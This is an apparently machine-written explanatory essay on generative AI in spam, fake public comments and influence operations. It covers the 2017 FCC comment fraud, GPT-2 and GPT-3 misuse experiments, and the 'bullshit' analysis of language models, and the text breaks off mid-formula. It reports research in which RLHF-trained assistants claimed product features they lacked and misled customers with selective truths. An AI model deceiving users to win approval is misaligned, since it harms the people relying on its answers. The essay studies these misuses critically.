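# Generative AI in Spam, Astroturfing and Other Uses Where Accuracy Matters Little

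## The claim, and the trade in bulk text before language models

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that writes new text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. LLMs reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Critics soon argued that LLMs most benefit people who need a lot of plausible text and lose little when some of it is false. The usual examples are spam, fake grassroots campaigns, websites that exist to carry advertising, and fake product reviews.

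These uses have a high error tolerance, meaning that a false statement does little harm to the person who publishes or sends it. The definition doesn't count harm to the reader, which may be great. A drug company that misstates a dose on a label can expect lawsuits, while a spammer who makes the same error in an email can expect almost no consequences, even though the error is just as dangerous to the patient.

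The way an LLM writes makes the argument plausible. At each step, the model gives every possible next word (or fragment of a word) a probability, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Fortune (2025), in an article on careless AI-written work in offices, described this as a design for producing likely text quickly, with no guarantee of meaningful insight. No step checks whether the text is true. A wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one, and can be just as probable where the training text had little on the subject. Developers have reduced such errors with further training and search tools, but models still make them.

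"Gain" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The cost gain is the fall in the cost of producing one usable item of text, which can be measured from working time and prices. The effect gain is the improvement in how well one item works, for example in clicks, replies or changed opinions. Measuring it takes an experiment that compares machine-written text with human text. The total gain is the value that everyone who puts the tool to a given use gets from it. This is much harder to measure, because somebody has to count the users, and people in covert trades don't publish accounts. The word "largest" in the claim most naturally refers to total gain, and testing it also requires a figure for programming or medicine to compare with the figure for spam.

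Most early warnings concerned the cost gain alone. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023), for instance, predicted that tools like ChatGPT would make fake lobbying campaigns cheaper and easier to run. *Slop, productivity, and why the AI-fueled world is going nowhere mighty fast* (2026), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, came closer to addressing total gain. It argued that generative AI floods the world with content that too often has little lasting value. Both arguments can be right even if the claim is wrong, because spam could become far cheaper to write while programmers gained more.

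### Four kinds of bulk text

Spam is unwanted messages or pages produced in bulk, usually to sell, defraud or attract clicks. The emails advertising "male-enhancement" pills that filled inboxes in the 2000s are the standard example.

Astroturfing means making a paid or organised campaign look like the spontaneous opinion of many independent people. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* quotes the New York Attorney General's definition, "disguising an orchestrated, paid campaign as a grassroots effort". In February 2018, South Carolina lawmakers received a flood of emails opposing a bill that threatened the sale of an energy company. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* reports that the state's House majority leader noticed one that appeared to come from a good friend, but from an address he had never seen the friend use. He phoned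 the friend and learned that the friend had not sent it.

A content farm is a site or account that publishes large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising or platform payments. Around 2010 the American company Demand Media did this by paying freelancers small flat fees to write how-to articles on whatever people were typing into search engines.

An influence operation is a campaign, run by a state or for hire, to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. Before the 2016 US presidential election, staff at the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg ran social media accounts posing as ordinary Americans. An influence operation that invents a crowd of supporters is also astroturfing.

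All four trades were running at scale before anyone had an LLM. Two cases from that period have unusually good numbers.

### What a spam email earned in 2008

Guesses about spammers' income used to range widely, up to "millions and millions of dollars every day" for a single operation. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, instead took a measurement by infiltrating a working spam business. It used Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's master servers issued orders, "proxy" machines relayed them, and "worker" machines sent the mail. The researchers ran eight proxies and altered the orders passing through, so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Nobody received any extra spam as a result. The copy of the online pharmacy worked normally up to the checkout button, which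 returned an error page, and the researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

The pharmacy campaign ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008, with these results:

| Stage | Number | Per million emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that workers had orders to send | 347,590,389 | 1,000,000 |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 238,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 30 |
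| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.08 |
| Value of the purchases | $2,731.88 | $7.86 |

Dividing the last figure in the middle column by the first gives the revenue per message:

$2,731.88 ÷ 347,590,389 ≈ $0.0000079

That is less than a thousandth of a cent. If writing each message had cost even one cent in labor, the total would have been over 1,200 times the campaign's revenue.

Even delivery looked too expensive. Kanich and colleagues cite an anecdotal retail price of a little under $80 per million emails, ten times the revenue those emails produced, or roughly $990 of mailing for each sale of about $98. The spammer probably kept only part of the $98, since pharmacies of this kind tended to pay commissions of 40 to 50%. The researchers' best explanation for the campaign is that Storm's owners were sending their own advertising over their own botnet, and so didn't pay the retail price. The eight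 proxies covered only about 1.5% of the network. Scaled up to the whole network, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, and some $3.5 million over a year of continuous sending.

I would not lean on the exact figures, and neither did the researchers.

The rates Kanich and colleagues reported are useful as orders of magnitude. The sample of 28 sales is tiny, and it counts people who tried to check out but may not have completed payment. Kanich and colleagues also warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

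Storm's owners had also automated the writing. Each worker received a template in a small macro language, along with lists of subject lines and other fillers, and assembled a different message for every address. Spammers had adopted this method because filters compared the content of messages and threw out repeats. Even so, in the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let only about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy emails into the inbox, Yahoo about 2, and Hotmail none. Filters could also block messages by sender, whatever the wording, and 81% of the workers that reported on their deliveries appeared on a public blocklist of spamming machines.

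The same data offer limited evidence of how much room there was for an effect gain. Storm ran two other campaigns in those weeks, which tried to trick people into installing its software by promising an electronic postcard or an April Fool joke. The April Fool emails drew 68 visits per million, against 30 for the pharmacy emails. So a different pitch could roughly double the clicks, but one campaign offered a free joke and the other sold pills, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the offer from that of the wording.

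### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and invited the public to comment, as US agencies almost always must. Officials say that only the substance of comments counts, but agencies often publish tallies, and a campaign can pay to inflate them.

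The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the proposed repeal of net neutrality were fake, Tali Arbel (2021) of the Associated Press reported in *New York Attorney General*. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality. Investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million, also in favour.

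The industry spent about 49 cents per comment, some 6,000 times the retail price of sending a spam email in 2008. Hardly any of that can have paid for writing, because most of the texts were prewritten or came from a template. The campaign was paying for names, and it hired lead generators (companies that collect and sell people's contact details) that were supposed to use gift cards and sweepstakes to recruit real people who would agree to sign.

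Almost all of them invented people or copied real people's details. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes one small advertising firm that said its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database that someone had dumped online in 2016, and most of the rest from an earlier FCC proceeding. BuzzFeed News had found traces of this in 2019, when its reporters checked samples of email addresses from a batch of 1.9 million comments against known data breaches. They found that 94% matched a single breach. No other large uploader's addresses overlapped with that breach by more than half. Media Bridge, the consultancy that uploaded the batch, denied any fraud and argued that most Americans appear in breached data anyway, which doesn't explain why so many of the addresses matched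 the same breach.

Three lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million over some 5.4 million comments, or about 81 cents each, and Techdirt reported a further $615,000 from three others in 2023. These payments came four to six years after the comments, and the contractors made them, not the broadband companies. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, although organisers had ignored warning signs. The companies that wanted the repeal could therefore tolerate almost any error in the comments.

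Internal documents showed that the campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The commission voted three to two for repeal, along party lines, but it might well have voted the same way without any comments.

The repeated wording had attracted attention long before the Attorney General reported. In November 2017, Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* grouped comments that scored at least 0.95 for textual similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. By that measure, only 6% of 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total. On 28 May, the FCC received 90,458 copies of the same message in one second.

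Duplicate comments are evidence of a campaign, but not necessarily of fraud. Pew Research Center pointed out that filing comments in bulk is not inherently wrong. The most common text, with 2.8 million copies, was a pro-neutrality form letter from an advocacy website. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, also treats mass letter-writing separately from fraud. Investigators used the repetition to decide where to look, then proved the fraud from the stolen names.

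Some of the campaigners had anticipated this problem and varied their wording. On 24 May, 86,237 comments arrived in one second, and no two were exactly alike. One complained that the Obama administration had "reversed a free-market policy that functioned supremely well for decades", another that it had "disrupted a free-market system that functioned fabulously smoothly for decades". This is a mail merge, in which a program fills each slot in a fixed sentence from a list of synonyms. Twenty slots with three options each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different texts. The Technology Policy Institute judged that such swaps made the form letters of 2017 harder to spot than those of 2014.

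The data scientist Jeff Kao told the ABA Journal's *What is the FCC going to do about millions of bot comments* that he became suspicious of the FCC comments because he doubted that even one person in 15 had commented. Writing on HackerNoon (2017), he explained that he removed exact duplicates, which left just under 3 million texts, and then converted each text into a list of numbers representing the average meaning of its words. Synonyms have similar numbers, so variants of one template landed close together even when they shared few words. The largest pro-repeal cluster held 1.3 million comments that made the same points in the same order, though nearly all were worded differently.

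Fewer than 800,000 comments fell outside every cluster. Kao read a random sample of 1,000 of these and found three that clearly favoured repeal. He disclosed that he had once clerked for an FCC commissioner who supported net neutrality. People who write their own letters to a regulator are also not a cross-section of the public. Still, the raw tally would have given a very different impression of what those people wanted.

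Copying thus cost almost nothing well before ChatGPT, but identical copies were easy to catch. Swapping synonyms helped some copies evade simple text matching, but the argument kept the same structure, which Kao's method could detect. An LLM can cheaply change the structure too, giving each supposed citizen a different argument, order and tone, as the AI-written public comments of 2025 and 2026 would show. The sender still has to get the names from somewhere else.

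## Forecasts of misuse and the first tests, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and declined to release it. GPT-2 could continue an opening line in the same style for a page or more. *Better language models* listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). None of these uses requires the text to be true, though an impersonator has to get a few details right.

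The worry was mainly about falling costs. OpenAI wrote that such technologies "are reducing the cost of generating fake content", and its researchers had already built a small example by training GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews. The model could then write a review for a chosen star rating and type of product.

The model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. A spammer can discard the bad samples after a quick look, but someone who wants a technical explanation may not be able to tell which samples are bad.

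OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. In February 2019 it published only a small version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the size of the full model. In May it published a version about three times as large and named its policy "staged release", meaning that it would study the effects of each version before publishing a larger one. Selected partners got the larger versions early. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

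### A thousand comments in Idaho

By then Max Weiss, a 21-year-old student at Harvard, had shown what the smallest version could do. While studying how advocacy groups influence legislation, he had noticed how much they valued federal agencies' public comment periods. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), that he wanted the agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies.

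Weiss chose a consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to make some recipients report that they were working. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Weiss gave GPT-2 further training on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states, with the place names changed to Idaho's. The model then produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that struck him as most coherent and relevant. The usable share (the fraction of outputs usable with at most light editing) was therefore 48%, close to OpenAI's estimate for familiar subjects.

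Over four days in October 2019, his program submitted all 1,001, which made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments the agency received. The website blocked his laptop after 897 comments but accepted the rest from other addresses. The form required only the comment itself, so Weiss did not have to find names, which had been the expensive part of the net neutrality campaign. When the comment period ended, he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

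Weiss put the cost at less than $100, or under ten cents per comment. That is far below the broadband industry's 49 cents, but Weiss didn't need to buy names and presumably didn't count his own time, so the comparison is a poor guide to the cost of the writing.

He then tested whether people could tell the machine-written comments from the others. Of 198 people who completed an online survey, 108 passed a preliminary test of whether they could recognise obviously garbled machine text. Each of the 108 judged 20 comments from a pool of 50 machine-written comments and 50 others. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

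People labelled about 69% of the machine comments as human, and about 67% of the human ones, so a comment's real origin made almost no difference to their judgment. Some citizens had left the words "[Insert Comment Here]" in their letters, and only 29% of the people who judged one such comment thought a human had sent it. Everyone who judged a machine-written comment from a supposed "physician and health educator" thought a human had written it.

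These conditions favored the model. Weiss had removed the worst half of the output by hand and kept the comments short, because longer ones are more likely to contain repetition and nonsense. His judges spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, and they were not officials who knew the policy. He also did not try the kind of software that had found the clusters of 2017.

Even the comments Weiss selected contained oddities. One supposed parent wrote, "My daughter was laid off from her job one week after her termination". Another comment was attributed to a nonexistent social worker with 35 years' experience. These inventions did Weiss no harm, but an official who believed them would have had false evidence about how Medicaid worked. Because Weiss withdrew the comments, his experiment could not show whether they would have changed the decision.

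### GPT-3 and six propaganda tasks

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, appeared in 2020. The company controlled who could use it, and gave free access to researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who wanted to know how much of a propagandist's work it could do. CSET's *Truth, Lies and Automation* (2021) reports on six tasks:

| Task | What GPT-3 had to produce | Result |
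|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline or other short prompt | Good, and more consistent after further training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to suit a different view | Reasonable with little human help, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Easily matched the style; effect on readers unknown |
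| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of a particular group, such as a religion | Credible within minutes, with a person working alongside |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change opinions on a policy | Changed survey answers, with people choosing the messages |

GPT-3 was best at the first task. The researchers gave it some tweets denying climate change, and it wrote more, including one that called climate change "the new communism". They also found that extreme headlines led to more consistent and less varied text than neutral ones.

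GPT-3 did worse on longer pieces. When the researchers asked for articles in the style of particular newspapers, their classifier attributed only 52% of the *New York Times* imitations to that paper. Further training improved the results a great deal, even with the older GPT-2. Andrew Lohn, one of the researchers, told Breaking Defense, in *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, that this took only a much smaller dataset and half an hour of training. But the classifier judged style, so an article could pass even if its facts were wrong and its argument made no sense. GPT-3 tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. When Lohn gave it word problems, it sometimes set them up correctly but got the answer wrong.

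For some propaganda these faults hardly mattered. QAnon is a conspiracy theory that grew out of cryptic anonymous posts about a secret ring of child abusers in the American elite. In a passage that Vice quoted, the CSET researchers observed that the vague and sometimes nonsensical style of those posts suited GPT-3, especially when its output was inconsistent. They added that the model's provably false statements were less of a problem there, since QAnon was already full of lies. This is an early statement of the argument from error tolerance by people who had tried the model on the task. It covers only the writing, as the researchers did not know how potential QAnon followers would respond to the results.

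They did measure responses in their opinion experiment on whether the United States should withdraw its troops from Afghanistan and whether it should impose sanctions on China. GPT-3 wrote short, tweet-style messages, people selected the best, and survey respondents read them and gave their views. After five messages against sanctions, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled.

The doubling may be less dramatic than it sounds, because the number of minds it represents depends on how few people opposed sanctions to begin with. Many Americans had probably given the subject little thought, and a survey guarantees that people see the messages, which a propagandist on Twitter can't do. The doubling also isn't an effect gain, because it doesn't compare GPT-3's messages with human ones. Stanford and Georgetown researchers made that comparison in a later experiment, which Huo described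 in *AI-generated text is hard to spot* (2023).

CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation campaign, but could help them write many more passable messages. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the researchers' view that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the fake American accounts of 2016. Its staff would have written less themselves and had more drafts to choose from. The researchers called their results a low-end estimate, since a government could devote more money and skill to the work. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so its failures on longer text are poor evidence about the models of 2026.

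### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent letters to politicians and counted the replies, whereas Weiss had asked people to guess who wrote a text. They described the experiment in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by Brookings in 2023.

Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner gave these to GPT-3 as examples and had it write new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, an average of four or five each, alternating between the students' letters and GPT-3's. The researchers reasoned that a busy politician would ignore a plainly robotic letter. Earlier studies had looked for discrimination the same way, by comparing replies to letters from people with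 different ethnic names.

The overall reply rate for GPT-3's letters was only about two percentage points lower than for the students'. It varied by subject:

| Subject | Reply rate for GPT-3's letters, compared with the students' |
|---|---|
| Gun control, health care | Virtually the same |
| Education | Higher, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Lower, by about four points |

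The significance of a two-percentage-point gap depends on how many letters get an answer. If legislators answered 20% of the students' letters, for instance, they would have answered 18% of GPT-3's, or a tenth fewer for the same number of letters. That difference would matter little to somebody who could send ten times as many.

A reply is also weak evidence that anyone believed the letter. Some offices answer almost everything, which narrows the gap between the two reply rates regardless of how well the letters are written. Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, a group that campaigns for open government, argued in Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* that using email limited the study, because legislators put more time into reaching people on social media.

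Some of GPT-3's mistakes were glaring. One letter began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." A puzzled legislator wrote back to ask whether the name was right, adding that some names, such as Corey and Leslie, can belong to either sex. GPT-3 also had trouble keeping to a consistent right-wing position on gun control. Yet gun control was one of the subjects on which its letters did as well as the students', which suggests that many offices either didn't notice the contradictions or didn't care.

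Kreps and Kriner thought a campaigner who wanted to avoid such slips would need a person to check the letters, which would defeat the purpose of automating them. But Weiss found the sifting fairly quick, because he only had to decide whether a short comment sounded sensible, not whether it was true.

### Capability without known users

In all three tests, researchers sent or showed the text. The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected that headlines saying GPT-3 could already dupe readers confused potential with real use. This criticism is fair to the headlines but less fair to CSET, whose researchers wrote that their study showed the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of automated propaganda. They believed China and Russia could use a model like GPT-3, but said it was hard to know whether they would. They also recommended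 that platforms concentrate on finding the fake accounts that spread such messages, because the text itself was too hard to distinguish from human writing.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, concluded that such public comments were not then a crisis for regulators and did not generally undermine the process, though it advised agencies to take precautions. Weiss had shown that a website would accept a thousand invented comments. That result is compatible with the article's conclusion, because agencies are supposed to weigh the substance of comments, not their number.

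The most comprehensive forecast of the period came out of a workshop in October 2021, where 30 experts discussed how language models might be used in influence operations. The resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), warned of campaigns that would be "highly scalable" and "perhaps even highly persuasive", and described its task as "inherently speculative". The "perhaps" was justified, because there was much less evidence that machine-written messages could change opinions than that they could be produced in bulk. Weiss had generated far more usable text than he needed for less than $100. Investigators documented real operations and comment campaigns only after ChatGPT gave the public access to a better model.

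## The argument that errors cost little in some uses, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered which uses suited it. They argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that it had been trained to produce plausible text but had no source of truth. Its answers were often excellent, but people who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell good ones from bad. When they asked it some basic questions about information security, most of its answers sounded plausible but were wrong. They advised against using it for education or health questions, and wrote that even a 10% failure rate was too high for many applications.

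They also described three kinds of task for which such a model could still be extremely useful:

- **The user can easily check the answer.** Their example was debugging. Once the model points out a bug, a programmer can usually confirm that it is there.
- **Truth is irrelevant.** People were already using ChatGPT for jokes and odd stories, including instructions in biblical verse for removing a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR.
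- **Part of the training text acts as a source of truth.** Many web pages exist in several languages, so a model can learn from correct translations. GPT-3 translated about as well as specialised software.

Jokes and stories are the only tasks on Narayanan and Kapoor's list where errors don't matter. They included debugging and translation, where the output has to be right, because users could catch the errors or because the model made few of them. They were more cautious about writing new code, since checking it might take longer than writing it by hand. They cited a study in which Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, produced insecure code 40% of the time, though the study gave no comparable figure for human programmers.

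Fiction also differs from spam in that readers of a novel, unlike readers of a fake review, know the text is made up. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned spammers only briefly, as people who had already used GPT-3 for search engine marketing and would be delighted with ChatGPT. They did not expect misinformation to overwhelm the web. They also doubted that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, but people quickly began to do so.

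In *Beware of botshit*, Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer (2024) later separated two questions that the list of three tasks combines: how much the truth of an answer matters, and how easily someone can verify it. "Botshit" is their word for made-up chatbot content that a person uses uncritically. The two questions yield four kinds of chatbot work, and Hannigan and his co-authors named a risk for each, including the kinds where truth matters less.

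### Bullshit as indifference to truth

Narayanan and Kapoor called ChatGPT the greatest bullshitter ever, using the word in a technical sense. Harry Frankfurt's 1986 philosophical essay *On Bullshit* had defined bullshit by the speaker's indifference to how things really are. Frankfurt illustrated the definition with a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who telephoned his friend Fania Pascal after she had her tonsils out. When she said she felt like a dog that had been run over, Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt interpreted the complaint to be that Pascal, though not lying about feeling bad, hadn't even tried to describe the feeling accurately.

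Liars need some idea of the truth to steer people away from it, while bullshitters can ignore the truth and may even say something correct. Frankfurt compared bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and still be objectionable because of how it was made. He found classic examples in advertising, public relations and politics. He also suggested that people caught bullshitting generally suffer less than people caught lying, which would mean that bullshitters could get away with many errors long before anyone automated bullshit.

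In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, applied this analysis to ChatGPT at length. They argued that LLMs are built to produce text that looks human, and that the same process produces both true and false sentences. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* concludes that "it's bullshitting even when it says true things". The philosophers objected to the usual term for false output, "hallucination", because it suggests that the model has misperceived something and that better inputs would fix the problem.

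The 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. It is confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind but less sure about the hard kind, which depends on whether a program can have intentions. The person using the program certainly can have them, and a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is true is bullshitting, whether or not the software is.

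This explains why an LLM suits a spammer, but it doesn't rule out users who care about truth, because they can check the output or build a system to check it.

The philosopher Sarah Fisher based a reply on that second possibility. She agreed that a model bullshits, in a sense adapted to machines, when it answers a factual question without assessing whether the answer is true. But developers can add an assessment by having the system search for sources before it answers, compare a draft with reference texts, or pass a calculation to other software. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It produced a detailed account of a garden party in 1992, with photographers. In November it answered the same question by saying that no such incident was on record. Fisher didn't know what had changed, and a single question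 proves little about how often such inventions occur.

Her standard is also rather easy to meet. The system only has to take some account of truth, even if its sources are poor and its answer is false. A chatbot that copies a wrong dose from a bad website no longer counts as bullshitting by this definition, but a drug company still couldn't use its answer.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into a number, which they called the Bullshit Index:

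BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability that the model internally assigns to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. The index is near 0 when the model's assertions closely follow its internal estimates, and 1 when the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because r would be close to −1. This matches Frankfurt's point that liars keep track of the truth.

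The researchers tested two small models from Meta's Llama family as assistants in a simulated shop. Customers wanted a particular feature and could see only the price, so they had to rely on the assistant for everything else. The researchers then compared the models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people rate highly. For the larger of the two models, the share of cases in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature changed as follows:

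| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had become less reliable at reporting the truth, though not much worse at recognizing it. The training also made customers happier, with more than 80% of the answers receiving the top rating. But customers made worse choices when the assistant misled them, and after training the most damaging tactic was making true statements that left out important facts.

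These percentages are a poor guide to commercial chatbots, because the models were small and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction above all. But they are evidence against the idea that every LLM is equally indifferent to truth. Before the extra training, the same model expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of the cases where it had no information, so a model's indifference to truth depends partly on what its developers reward.

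### Who pays for a mistake

Indifference explains how errors get into a text, but not whether they matter to the sender. They may not matter for at least three reasons: nobody checks the text, someone else bears the consequences, or the text only has to exist and be counted.

Some office reports go unchecked. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024), Molly White noted that businesspeople were using LLMs to write long, nearly identical reports that they were required to produce regularly. She asked whether anyone was reading these reports if mediocre generated ones were good enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable when circumstances make people talk about things they don't understand. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, accepted this explanation only up to a point, but it fits compulsory reports rather well. Generating such a report saves an employee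 time, though the employer could save the same time by abolishing it. An error that nobody notices this month may also matter a great deal if an auditor opens the file next year.

On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, the errors caused trouble for people other than those who posted them. Users earn points for answers, and points bring privileges such as fewer advertisements. Narayanan and Kapoor recounted that within days of ChatGPT's release, users had posted thousands of incorrect answers generated with it. The answers were in the right style, so experts had to examine them before the site could remove them. Accuracy mattered much less to the users who pasted in these answers, and might earn points for them, than to the experts and anyone who tried the code. The company banned generated answers within a week, so posting them then carried some risk.

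Some texts achieve most of their effect just by being received. In *Plausible Sentence Generators*, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow (2023) described trying to recover $439.85 from an airline that had left him stranded overnight in New York. He drafted a stern letter and pasted it into a legal help website, which used a language model to turn it into one so menacing that it frightened him. He didn't think the new letter was well written, but he thought it was a good threat because it looked expensive, as though the sender had already paid a law firm hundreds of dollars and would pay more. He had only just posted it and didn't know whether it would work.

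Doctorow expected such letters to lose their force once everyone knew they took no effort to write. As a campaigner, he had seen this happen with online forms that helped people write to lawmakers and regulators. Officials at first treated each message like a letter that had taken somebody an afternoon. The messages were very effective until officials realised how easy they were to send and gave them less weight. The same could happen to academic references. A professor told Doctorow that everyone in the department now generated them from a few bullet points, and that students had started asking for more.

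A text that only has to be counted can contain almost any error, but its value depends on how much effort people think it took. The first campaign to automate its letters may gain a lot, but recipients may stop counting letters once many campaigns do the same.

### From harmless errors to large gains

A few months later, Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, asked whether AI companies could earn enough to cover their enormous costs. He divided the possible customers by how serious an error would be for them. A radiologist might value a second opinion from an AI, but would have to study each X-ray for as long as before and then look again whenever the two disagreed. That would make radiology more accurate but also more expensive, while the companies were promising investors that customers would "do more with less". Customers who could live with errors, such as children who wanted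 pictures of their role-playing characters, would not pay much. Doctorow could not think of any low-stakes use that would bring in a lot of money.

If he was right, the uses where errors matter least are also the least valuable, so the claim that they offer the largest gains is wrong. But his argument has two gaps.

Doctorow was estimating what customers would pay AI companies, which can be far less than what the customers gain. A fraudster with a cheap subscription might steal thousands of dollars. A false statement does the fraudster little harm, because the whole message is already false, and one success can cover the expense of many failed attempts. Fraud is therefore a plausible low-stakes, high-dollar use, if only the sender's stakes count. Doctorow mentioned fraud in passing but left it out of his estimate.

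He also overlooked work that has to be right but is easy to check, which Narayanan and Kapoor had put first on their list a year earlier. A programmer can often check AI-written code by running it, whereas a radiologist can't easily check an AI's reading without doing the reading again.

White's experience supports this second objection. She was known as a critic of cryptocurrency, and she put off writing about AI until she had used the tools properly. She found coding by far the most compelling use. ChatGPT wrote her a short program to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, and she only had to change the file's location to make it work. But when she worked on a browser extension, Copilot kept suggesting plausible code that didn't work, and she turned it off. Proofreading gave mixed results. In one newsletter, a model flagged eight possible problems, and five were real errors,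 including one inside a quotation. She could dismiss the other three at a glance because she knew what she had meant to write.

White found LLM text good enough for search engine filler, marketing copy and fake reviews, but she doubted that anyone should produce most of it. Her ranking is one person's judgement, and she had no reason to try the tools on spam. Even so, she was a sceptic who looked for useful applications, and the best one she found was in work where mistakes have consequences.

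The strongest version of the opposite view comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *Generative AI, Bullshit as a Service*, which asserts that "the most common uses" of generative AI are spamming, cheating and faking. It offers examples but no count. The next paragraph qualifies this, describing the spammers and cheats as a majority "if not in number in the level of noise". Noise is a bad measure of how common a use is, because one spammer can publish ten thousand pages that everybody sees, while the public doesn't notice the bugs that thousands of programmers fix.

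The flaw in the argument is the step from "errors do not matter here" to "gains are largest here". Tolerating errors saves the user the cost of checking, but the gain also depends on what the text is worth, how many people need it and what it cost to write before. Storm's templates, for example, had already made spam emails almost free to write. If a piece of work used to cost $100 and checking the AI's version costs $30, the user still saves up to $70, while the most anyone can save on a fake review that used to cost $5 is $5.

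Rivalry may reduce the total gain further. If one restaurant buys fake praise, it may win customers from its neighbours, but if they all do, the advantage largely cancels out and each has to keep buying. Doctorow expected a similar race between bullshit and the filters against it, in which more of either would lead to more of the other. The volume of text could then grow enormously while its producers ended up little better off.

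The argument from error tolerance is more convincing about who could use LLMs first than about who gains most from them over time. In December 2022 a spammer could start using an unreliable model immediately, while a hospital had good reason to wait. Models have become more accurate since then, which does little for a spammer who never needed accuracy but may help a hospital a great deal.

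## What cheaper writing saves, and the objection that writing was never the bottleneck, 2023

How much a propagandist saves by using an unreliable model depends mostly on how long the text would take to write by hand and how long someone needs to review the model's version. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) puts both into a formula. Micah Musser worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre that had tested GPT-3 on propaganda tasks in 2021. His analysis covers only the cost of producing short social media posts.

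### Musser's cost model

Suppose a propagandist pays writers a wage of w dollars an hour, and each of them writes L posts an hour. One post then costs:

w / L

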